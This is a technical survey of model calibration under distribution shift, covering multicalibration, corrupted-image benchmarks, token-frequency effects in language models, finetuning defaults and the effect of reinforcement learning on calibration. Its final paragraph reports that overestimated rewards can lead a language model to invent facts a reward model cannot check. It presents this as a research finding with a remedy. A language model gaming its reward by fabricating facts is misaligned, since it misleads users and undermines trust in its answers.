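Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so the collection could include women, people over 75 and women over 75. Among women with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% should be ill. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a fairness requirement, because predictions can be calibrated overall and still be systematically wrong for a minority. The coarse model is not multicalibrated if the collection includes group A.

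A model that is right within many groups should also be right in populations that mix those groups differently. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) proved a theorem based on this idea in *Universal adaptability*. They use a weaker condition called multiaccuracy, which requires the average of c(x) × (y − p(x)) over the source population to lie between −α and α for every function c in a chosen collection, where α is a small tolerance. If c is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition constrains the mean prediction in that group. If c is 1 everywhere, the condition is calibration in the large.

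Suppose the collection contains a function c close to the density ratio w. No single error y − p(x) is larger than 1, so replacing w by c in the drift formula gives

size of the drift ≤ α + average gap between c(x) and w(x)

Kim and colleagues compare this approach with propensity score weighting, the standard method, which reweights labelled source data to resemble the new population. They prove that the multiaccurate model's error in estimating the mean is at most that of propensity weighting plus the same two terms. Propensity weighting requires a separate fit to unlabelled data from each new population, whereas a developer can train the multiaccurate model on source data alone and then average its predictions over any new population.

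An algorithm called MCBoost produces such a model:

1. Start with any model and calculate its errors on labelled source data.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the errors from the inputs.
3. If the regression finds a pattern, adjust the predictions to reduce it.
4. Repeat until no pattern larger than the tolerance remains.

For the coarse model, the regression would find the errors of +0.2 and −0.2, and removing them would give the precise model.

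### Predicting mortality in another survey

Kim and colleagues tested this on two US health surveys linked to death records. Within 15 years, 27.7% of the 20,050 adults in the source survey, NHANES, had died, compared with 17.6% of the 19,738 adults in the target survey, NHIS. Age explains much of this gap, since 20% of the NHANES sample was 70 or older, compared with 11% of the NHIS sample. If NHIS adults had died at the same rate as NHANES adults in their age group, 20.6% of them would have died.

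The table shows the size of the error in estimated NHIS mortality, in percentage points.

| Method | Everyone | Women | Aged 18–24 | Aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES mortality, unadjusted | 10.10 | 8.63 | 1.57 | 4.22 |
| Propensity weighting | 2.37 | 2.40 | 0.00 | 3.53 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 2.43 | 6.03 | 0.51 |
| Random forest trained on weighted data | 0.35 | 1.89 | 5.18 | 0.25 |
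| Random forest after MCBoost | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.19 |

MCBoost reduced the forest's error overall and in 11 of the 12 demographic groups, all except people aged 75 and over. The forest had predicted about 8% mortality for people aged 18 to 24, when the true figure was 2.2%, and its prediction for people aged 65 to 74 was too low. Predictions that stay too close to the overall average would produce both errors. Training the forest on weighted data gave the best overall estimate, but this requires data from the target population.

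The theorem assumes covariate shift, so it does not cover new equipment that produces more false positives. The collection of functions must also suit the shift. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated voter turnout from 31,319 online interviews and exaggerated the difference between the source and target populations. MCBoost with linear (ridge) regression kept the error low. MCBoost with decision trees made considerable errors when a logistic model defined the shift, but not when a tree did.

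Multiaccuracy also guarantees only that the mean prediction is correct. Suppose everyone in group A has a true risk of 70%, but the model predicts 90% for half of them and 50% for the other half. The mean prediction for group A is correct in any mix of groups A and B, but each individual prediction is off by 20 percentage points. Full multicalibration would rule out these errors.

Later work extends the theory beyond averages. *HappyMap* (2023) applies it to prediction and uncertainty estimates in unseen populations, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) applies it to treatment effects. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) states a two-part theorem, with one part on adapting to unseen target populations and the other on how multicalibration itself transfers under covariate shift. The theorem's conditions again involve how well the chosen functions can approximate the density ratio.

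It is easier to get source data that cover every kind of target input for surveys than for images. A survey analyst can list groups by age, sex and income, and the source data contain some people from each. If no training photograph is badly blurred, the density ratio for badly blurred photographs is infinite, and no adjustment based on source data can guarantee correct predictions for them.

### Corrupted images

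*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. It used image corruptions from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which include noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Applying 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity gave 80 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Ovadia and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, since a blurred picture of a cat still shows a cat, although many of the altered images have no close counterpart in the training data.

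The table shows ECE for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. Its three figures are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile over the corrupted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7%, 12.7%, 28.8% | 5.7%, 10.2%, 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2%, 4.9%, 18.0% | 3.1%, 7.2%, 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1%, 3.4%, 17.4% | 1.7%, 4.3%, 10.9% |
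| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1%, 3.7%, 11.0% | 2.2%, 3.2%, 5.3% |

Temperature scaling more than halved the median expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10, but the ECE was still at least 18.0% on a quarter of the corrupted test sets. The temperature is fitted on clean validation images, so it corrects only the overconfidence found there. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

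Dropout averages many predictions from one network, with a random set of units switched off for each prediction. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. If ten networks are each confident about a strange image but choose different classes, their average is much less confident. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. However, if every network predicts the same class too often, averaging can't correct this, because the ensemble's mean prediction is the average of its members' mean predictions.

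The results were different for a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, where about 25% of the examples are positive. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by randomly replacing categories in the data. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%, and the ensemble's median ECE was 10.0%, no better than a single network's.

### Eight realistic shifts

Artificial corruptions may not represent the changes that occur in practice. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight datasets with more realistic shifts.

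| Dataset | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 and Entity30 (photographs) | 17 and 30 | subpopulations within each class |
| CameLyon (tissue images) | 2 | staining |
| EMBED (mammograms) | 4 | scanner |
| CXR (chest X-rays) | 2 | scanner, patients and class frequencies |
| RETINA (photographs of the retina) | 5 | equipment, patients and class frequencies |
| iCam (photographs of wildlife) | 182 | location and class frequencies |
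| DomainNet (pictures of objects) | 345 | photographs replaced by drawings and other styles, and class frequencies |

The class frequencies also change in four of these datasets, so the calibration error on those four combines the effects of label shift and other changes.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared five training losses: cross-entropy, focal loss, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, and a combination of the last two called ER+LS. Entropy regularisation subtracts a multiple of the prediction's entropy from the loss, which favours less certain predictions. With their settings, a two-class model that fully minimised ER+LS would predict about 94% for inputs with a true probability of 98%. If the model had to give every input the same prediction, it would minimise the loss by predicting about 14% for a class that makes up 10% of the data.

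Without post-hoc calibration, training with both entropy regularisation and label smoothing (ER+LS) gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight datasets and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was 50% lower than that of cross-entropy. Neither technique did as well alone.

The improvement often came with worse calibration on the source data. We would expect this from a loss that makes predictions less certain everywhere, since lower confidence offsets overconfidence on shifted data but may be unnecessary on source data. Once the researchers calibrated the models after training, no loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy.

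They compared ten ways of calibrating after training, including temperature scaling, isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function) and an energy-based method that sets a temperature for each image. The methods worked best under shift when the calibration set also included unrelated images of textures, labelled as equally likely to belong to every class. About one texture image for every ten ordinary images worked well. Temperature scaling with these images was at least as good as the energy-based method, which was designed for shifted data.

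A two-class example shows why texture images can improve calibration under shift but worsen it on source data. Suppose a network is equally confident on every image and right on 90% of source images. Ordinary temperature scaling sets its confidence to 90%. Adding one texture image, labelled 50/50, for every ten ordinary images lowers the best-fitting confidence to (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5)/1.1, or 86%. If accuracy under shift is 75%, the calibration error under shift falls from 15 points to 11, but the error on source data rises from zero to almost 4. Roschewitz and colleagues found a trade-off between source and shifted calibration on five of their datasets.

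Models that started from foundation models (large pretrained image networks) were better calibrated on both source and shifted data than models trained from scratch. ER+LS again gave the best predictions under shift before post-hoc calibration, this time on six datasets. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging worked best under shift, while using texture images in calibration often made it worse. Averaging already lowers confidence, so lowering it further can make an ensemble underconfident.

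### Falling confidence and growing overconfidence

Kang and colleagues found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs move towards the optimal constant solution (OCS), which here is the class frequencies. This is compatible with the increase in overconfidence in these measurements, because accuracy can fall faster than confidence.

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. They assume ten equally common classes and the same confidence for every prediction, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes.

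| | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Shifted images, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 50% | 50% |
| Confidence | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 25 points | 0 |
| KL divergence from the prediction to the OCS | 1.99 | 1.19 | 0.51 |

The predictions on shifted inputs are much closer to the OCS, but overconfidence has grown from 1 point to 25. To stay calibrated, the network would have had to move its predictions even further towards the class prior.

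Evidence from actual networks is consistent with this. In a text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues found that most methods gave more uncertain predictions for newsgroup posts on unfamiliar topics than for ordinary test posts, and were most uncertain on text from an unrelated source. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* that average confidence tends to overstate accuracy on shifted data. However, Kang and colleagues found exceptions in which confidence did not fall under shift.

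### Which classes networks predict on corrupted images

Average confidence doesn't show which classes receive the probability. Measurements of predicted labels suggest that networks often favour a few classes when they can't recognise an image. If they fell back on the training class prior, a network trained on ten equally common classes should spread its probability evenly over them.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that a 56-layer network had an accuracy of 93.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 41.6% on images with Gaussian noise. The network misclassified many of the noisy images as frogs (class 7 in the paper's numbering), even though each class made up 10% of the training images.

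The pattern also appears across many corruptions. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) measured how evenly predicted labels were spread over the classes on corrupted ImageNet images. The rank correlation between this evenness and accuracy was above 0.95, and networks that generalised poorly assigned most images to a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) uses both confidence and evenness to estimate, without labels, how well a model works.

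Lu and colleagues measured pseudo-label shift, the smallest share of predicted labels that would have to change for the predicted class mix to match the true one. If ten classes each make up 10% of the images, but a network labels 46% of the images as frogs and 6% as each of the other nine classes, the pseudo-label shift is 36%, so at least 36% of the network's labels are wrong. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, pseudo-label shift had a strong positive correlation with the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

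In both datasets, the classes are equally common in training and testing. A large pseudo-label shift therefore means that the predicted labels have moved away from the training class prior, which is evidence against a simple account in which predictions stay anchored to that prior.

The distribution of predicted labels can differ from the mean prediction. Suppose a network can extract nothing from any image and gives each one a 10.9% probability of "frog" and 9.9% for every other class. It labels every image a frog, although its mean prediction is almost equal to the training class prior. Its confidence and accuracy would both be close to 10%, so it would be nearly calibrated. Lu and colleagues found larger calibration errors where the class mix was more distorted, so complete reversion to the prior can't explain their results.

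If confidence stays high, the mean prediction also becomes distorted. If a model labelled 46% of images as frogs and had 75% confidence on every image, its mean predicted probability of "frog" would be about 36%. This figure comes from assumed numbers, however, and the measurements above concern the most probable label, so they don't show how far the mean prediction usually moves on corrupted images.

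Results from the age-prediction network that Kang and colleagues studied suggest that the collapse may occur because noise contains features that a network has learned to associate with a particular class. Alternatively, the network's constants may favour some classes even though all were equally common in training. Class frequencies can still have some influence. When given unrelated images, the long-tailed CIFAR-10 network of Choi and colleagues more often predicted classes that were common in training.

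The collapse can mislead methods that monitor models without labels. Lu and colleagues estimate a model's error from the distance between its predictions and the source class frequencies. Their method assumes that the true class frequencies have barely changed, so a collapse onto frogs raises the estimated error. On eleven datasets, its estimates were up to three times as accurate as those of existing methods. Label-shift methods would instead treat the same predictions as a real increase in frogs, and prior correction would then shift even more predictions to that class.

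## Token and answer frequencies in language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. Its input is the text so far, and the correct label is the next token. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns a probability to each of 50,257 tokens at every position. Developers first train a language model to minimise cross-entropy on a large body of text. The result is a base model, which they can train further to make a chat model.

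For a base model, the best constant prediction is the unigram distribution, which is each token's share of the training text. If "the" makes up 5% of the tokens, this prediction gives it a probability of 5%. GPT-2 has no separate bias for each token, but its final layer normalisation adds a learned constant to the features, which lets the output weights give every token a fixed offset.

Token frequencies are very unequal, so language models offer a better test of prior anchoring than image classifiers trained on balanced datasets, where the class prior is uniform.

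### Frequencies first, context later

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, followed four models through training: two transformers modelled on GPT-2 and BERT, and two LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. At about 200 points in training, they measured how well each model predicted 611 words that children learn early, using surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word.

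Every word started at the surprisal of random guessing, 14.9 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Many then moved towards the surprisal that raw token frequencies would give, even "lollipop", a word so rare that its frequency gives a worse prediction than chance. For a word that makes up one in a million tokens, the surprisal would rise from 14.9 to 19.9 bits. The bias gradient explains this rise, because the mean prediction of 1 in 30,000 exceeds the word's frequency and training therefore lowers its logit. If the logits had only stayed small, the surprisal would have remained at 14.9 bits.

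Chang and Bergen also compared whole predictions with the unigram distribution on 16,000 held-out sequences. In all four models, the KL divergence between the two fell early in training and later rose, most clearly in the LSTMs. As the models diverged from the unigram distribution, they kept approaching the bigram distribution, which predicts each token from its immediate neighbours, and later diverged from that too. The transformers had no built-in bias toward neighbouring tokens, so architecture doesn't explain the bigram phase. Word frequency alone explained 91 to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, but only 1% of the variation in when children did.

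Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea with artificial text in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They drew tokens at random according to their frequency in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, and measured those models' loss on the result. The unigram distribution is the best possible prediction for such text, with a loss of 2.89 bits per byte. Any loss above that is the KL divergence from the token frequencies to the model's predictions, so the test measures how close a model is to the constant solution.

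In models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, this loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 of training, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. Loss on text generated from bigram frequencies followed the same pattern but reached its low point slightly later. The random seed made very little difference.

The second fall in loss has a different cause from the first. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position in a sequence. In later checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model, it fell as the model read more of the sequence, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning, the use of patterns in the text so far. The late model therefore returns to predicting token frequencies only after reading some of the artificial text. It might be estimating the frequencies from that text, or detecting that the text is random and using frequencies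 learned in training. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the artificial text had the same token frequencies as the training data. Only estimating frequencies from the text would help a model adapt to new ones.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, later found the same order in other kinds of network. They compared over 1,400 checkpoints of transformers and of Mamba and RWKV models, which process text without a transformer's attention mechanism. In every family, the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and word frequency peaked first, followed by the correlations with probabilities based on two-word sequences, three-word sequences, and so on up to five. The correlation with word frequency then declined, and fell further in larger models.

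The early phase resembles how small networks learn label frequencies before they learn to tell inputs apart. The reason for this order is less certain. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour whatever patterns are most common in their data, and that real data happen to contain many simple ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that deliberately changing the training data would give the strongest evidence about its influence, but that researchers rarely do this at realistic scales because of the cost.

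### Neurons that adjust confidence

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined whether the trained 410-million-parameter Pythia model still relies on token frequencies when the context gives little information. Over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, less certain predictions (those with higher entropy) tended to be closer to token frequencies, as measured by KL divergence from the unigram distribution.

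Prior anchoring would produce this correlation, but so would weaker explanations. Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 60%, 30% and 10%. A prediction of 98%, 1% and 1% diverges from those frequencies by 0.96 nats, and a uniform prediction diverges by 0.20 nats. A model that became less certain by moving towards equal probabilities would therefore come closer to the frequencies without using them.

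The neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in the model's last layer are better evidence. They first defined a frequency direction in the logits, by taking the log of each token's frequency and subtracting the average. Adding this direction to equal logits gives exactly the unigram distribution. They then tested each neuron in three steps:

1. Replace the neuron's activation with its average value, and record the mean absolute change in the loss. This is the total effect.
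2. Repeat the replacement, but restore the logits' original component along the frequency direction. The remaining change in the loss is the direct effect.
3. Calculate 1 − direct effect / total effect, the proportion of the neuron's effect that depends on the frequency direction.

A few neurons had a high proportion and also considerably changed the distance between predictions and token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues call them token frequency neurons. The proportion reached about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small and the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the Pythia model, removing these neurons changed the distance about as much as removing the entropy neurons described below. In GPT-2 Small, removing the entropy neurons changed it much more.

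Entropy neurons lower confidence indirectly. They add a large amount to the features in directions that the output weights almost ignore. The final layer normalisation then scales all features down to a standard size, which shrinks the differences between logits. This is like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input, and it rarely changes which token is most probable. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

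Both kinds of neuron limit the loss from confident errors. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident that the repetition will continue, and one entropy neuron counteracts this. Holding that neuron at its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70% on artificial repetitions and up to 20% on natural ones. In general, removing the neuron slightly improved predictions that were already right but increased the loss on confident mistakes.

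One token frequency neuron in the 410-million-parameter model brought predictions closer to token frequencies by making common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average favours common tokens more than their frequency justifies. Its average prediction could still be correct, because even a calibrated model's average log-odds can lie further from zero than the prior's. With the strong test in the disease example, the predictions average 10%, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.20, but the patients' log-odds average −3.09.

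These experiments show that some language models contain components that move predictions towards or away from token frequencies, but not how much a model's behaviour under uncertainty depends on them. Stolfo and colleagues studied only the last layer, used entropy and distance from token frequencies as rough measures of confidence, and found effects that varied between models.

### The default answer to unfamiliar questions

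To turn a base model into an assistant, developers usually start with supervised finetuning, which continues cross-entropy training on example questions and answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that this changes the model's default answers to unfamiliar questions, which come to resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions during finetuning. In the 2023 work Kang led on classifiers trained from scratch, predictions moved towards the average of the whole training set.

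Kang and colleagues finetuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four answer options. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model, prompted with a few examples, gave a low probability to the correct answer. The two models' training data differed only in the labels of the unfamiliar questions. The correct answers to these questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D for the first model, and split equally between B and C for the second. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly for both models.

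On familiar test questions, both models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

The second model's default approached the answer mix of the unfamiliar finetuning questions alone, which differed from the mix of the whole finetuning set. If 80% of the questions had been familiar, for example, the mix of the whole set would have been 20% A, 30% B, 30% C and 20% D.

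The gradient of the last-layer weights gives a reason to expect this. If a feature marks unfamiliar questions, the model's mean prediction on the unfamiliar questions in the finetuning set should match the frequencies of their answers. Kang and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of learning. The base model already links familiar questions to their answers, so finetuning can build on those links. For unfamiliar questions, learning the best blind guess is an easier way to lower the loss.

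Predicting the training answer frequencies on unfamiliar questions is right when those questions have the same answer mix, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose a model gives 49% each to B and C and 1% each to A and D. If all four answers are equally common among the new questions, its cross-entropy is 2.66 nats, compared with 1.39 for equal probabilities.

The same mechanism can teach a model to admit ignorance. Kang and colleagues finetuned three models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers:

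| Finetuning labels | Answers as questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answer for every question | more and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | more and more "I don't know" |
| Same share of "I don't know", but not reserved for unfamiliar questions | no change in how often the model answered "I don't know" |

"I don't know" appeared equally often in the finetuning data for the second and third models, so its overall frequency can't explain the difference between them. The difference came from which questions had that label. The evidence comes from one base model. The test questions came from the same datasets as the finetuning questions, so the results don't show how a model responds when a question also differs in style or format.

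### Answer labels in prompts

A prompt can create a default answer without any finetuning. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues studied GPT-3 on tasks such as classifying reviews, with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The model tended to predict labels that were frequent among those examples, that appeared near the end of the prompt, or whose names were common in its training text.

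Their correction, called contextual calibration, replaces the input with text that has no content, such as "N/A", and records the model's probability for each label. It then divides the label probabilities in later predictions by the recorded ones and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if the model gives "positive" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 60% for a real review, the correction divides 60% by 70% for "positive" and 40% by 30% for "negative". After rescaling, the probability of "positive" for that review falls to 39%.

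This is the prior correction for label shift, with the prediction for "N/A" in place of the old class prior and equal new frequencies. Its accuracy therefore depends on both substitutions. The prediction for "N/A" may not match the old prior, because a model may treat missing content as evidence, just as a network may treat missing features as a sign of health. And if most reviews are positive, aiming for equal frequencies introduces a new error. The MMLU results add another difficulty, because a finetuned model can have a different default for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones, and a single "N/A" input can't measure both.

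### Calibration over meanings

Asked for the capital of France, a chatbot might write "Paris" or "It's Paris", so the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measure confidence over meanings instead. They sample 50 answers to each question, group those that mean the same, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. If the model is calibrated in this sense, its most common answer is right for 70% of the questions with that confidence.

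Next-token training never scores meanings, so it doesn't obviously produce this kind of calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation that extends a result by Błasiok and colleagues, which is that a model is calibrated when no post-processing of its predictions can lower the loss. The explanation has three steps, some better supported than others.

The first step is to prove that, for any grouping of answers, a model is confidence-calibrated over the groups if and only if no confidence-based adjustment can lower its cross-entropy. Such an adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording in the most probable group by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, then rescales all probabilities to sum to 1. If a model is 70% confident on many questions but right on only 60% of them, multiplying the probability of its favoured answers by 0.64 and rescaling lowers its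 confidence to 60% and reduces cross-entropy by 0.023 nats per question.

The second step is the assumption that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Błasiok and colleagues conjectured this for classifiers, and later theory supports a weaker version.

A language model writes one token at a time, so it must start adjusting its probabilities before it has written the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network is enough to make this adjustment if the model can predict, at each point, how likely its finished answer is to fall in the largest group. The model does not have to identify the correct answer. A base model should therefore be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

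More than 650 evaluations tested this on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. The questions came from TriviaQA, SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), GSM8K (school mathematics) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, were tested only on mathematics.

| Model and style of answer | Calibration over meanings |
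|---|---|
| Base model, a word or a sentence | good in nearly all cases |
| Base model, chain of thought | underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, a word or a sentence | often poor, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain of thought | underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, calibration didn't depend on size or accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. In earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, larger base models were better calibrated.

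The third step fails with chain of thought, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The underconfidence depends partly on how the researchers define confidence. If 60% of the sampled answers to every question are right, the most common answer is always right, so confidence is 60% and accuracy is 100%.

To test the third step more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues added a small set of extra weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict the model's own distribution of final answers to GSM8K questions, for all three styles of answer. Calibration was worse where this distribution was harder to learn, mainly with chain of thought. The comparison has only 15 points, but it agrees with the theory, and the method can predict calibration without using the correct answers.

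Base language models are more reliably calibrated than the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to training practice. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers often continue as long as accuracy improves.

The argument applies to questions like those in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model trained on human writing may confidently repeat the errors. Their results concern only confidence calibration, not the mean prediction for each answer. The models they tested had open weights and date from 2025 or earlier, so the measurements don't cover the leading systems of 2026.

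### Where reinforcement learning ends the argument

After supervised finetuning, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of scoring the probability it gave to a known answer. The cross-entropy argument does not apply to this stage, because the best constant prediction no longer matches how often each answer appears in the training data.

Suppose a model can't tell a group of questions apart, and the correct answer is B for 40% of them and A, C or D for 20% each. Cross-entropy is lowest if the model gives B a probability of 40%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and q_A to q_D are the probabilities of choosing each answer, the average reward is

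0.4 × q_B + 0.2 × (q_A + q_C + q_D)

This is largest when q_B is 100%. The model would then always answer B, with a confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 40%.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which softens this effect. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the new answer distribution to the starting one, the best probability of each answer is proportional to

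starting probability × exp(average reward for that answer / λ)

If the model starts with the correct answer frequencies, a λ of 1 raises the probability of B from 40% to 45%, and a λ of 0.1 raises it to 83%. A weak penalty therefore makes even a calibrated starting model substantially overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised finetuning, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. Instruction tuning as such therefore doesn't explain the miscalibration. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one that people or another model preferred. It isn't strictly reinforcement learning, but like reinforcement learning it no longer scores the probabilities of answers with a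 proper loss. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, though it doesn't rule it out.

A model trained by reinforcement learning can still have a default answer that depends on the rewards. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to answer or abstain, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A random guess on a four-option question therefore earns −1.75 on average. When the reward for abstaining was also −3, the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. It abstained more often when the reward for abstaining was 0, in which case answering has a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

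Label frequencies can also affect a language model through its reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to classify answers as correct or incorrect. Half of the familiar training examples were correct, while the unfamiliar ones were either all correct or all incorrect, depending on the model. Each model's predictions for unfamiliar answers moved towards the label that its unfamiliar training examples had.

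Overestimated rewards can encourage a language model to invent facts that the reward model can't check. Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards tend to do more harm than underestimated ones, so they designed reward models that avoid overestimating on unfamiliar inputs. Language models trained with these reward models wrote more reliably factual biographies and plot summaries than those trained with standard reward models or supervised finetuning alone.
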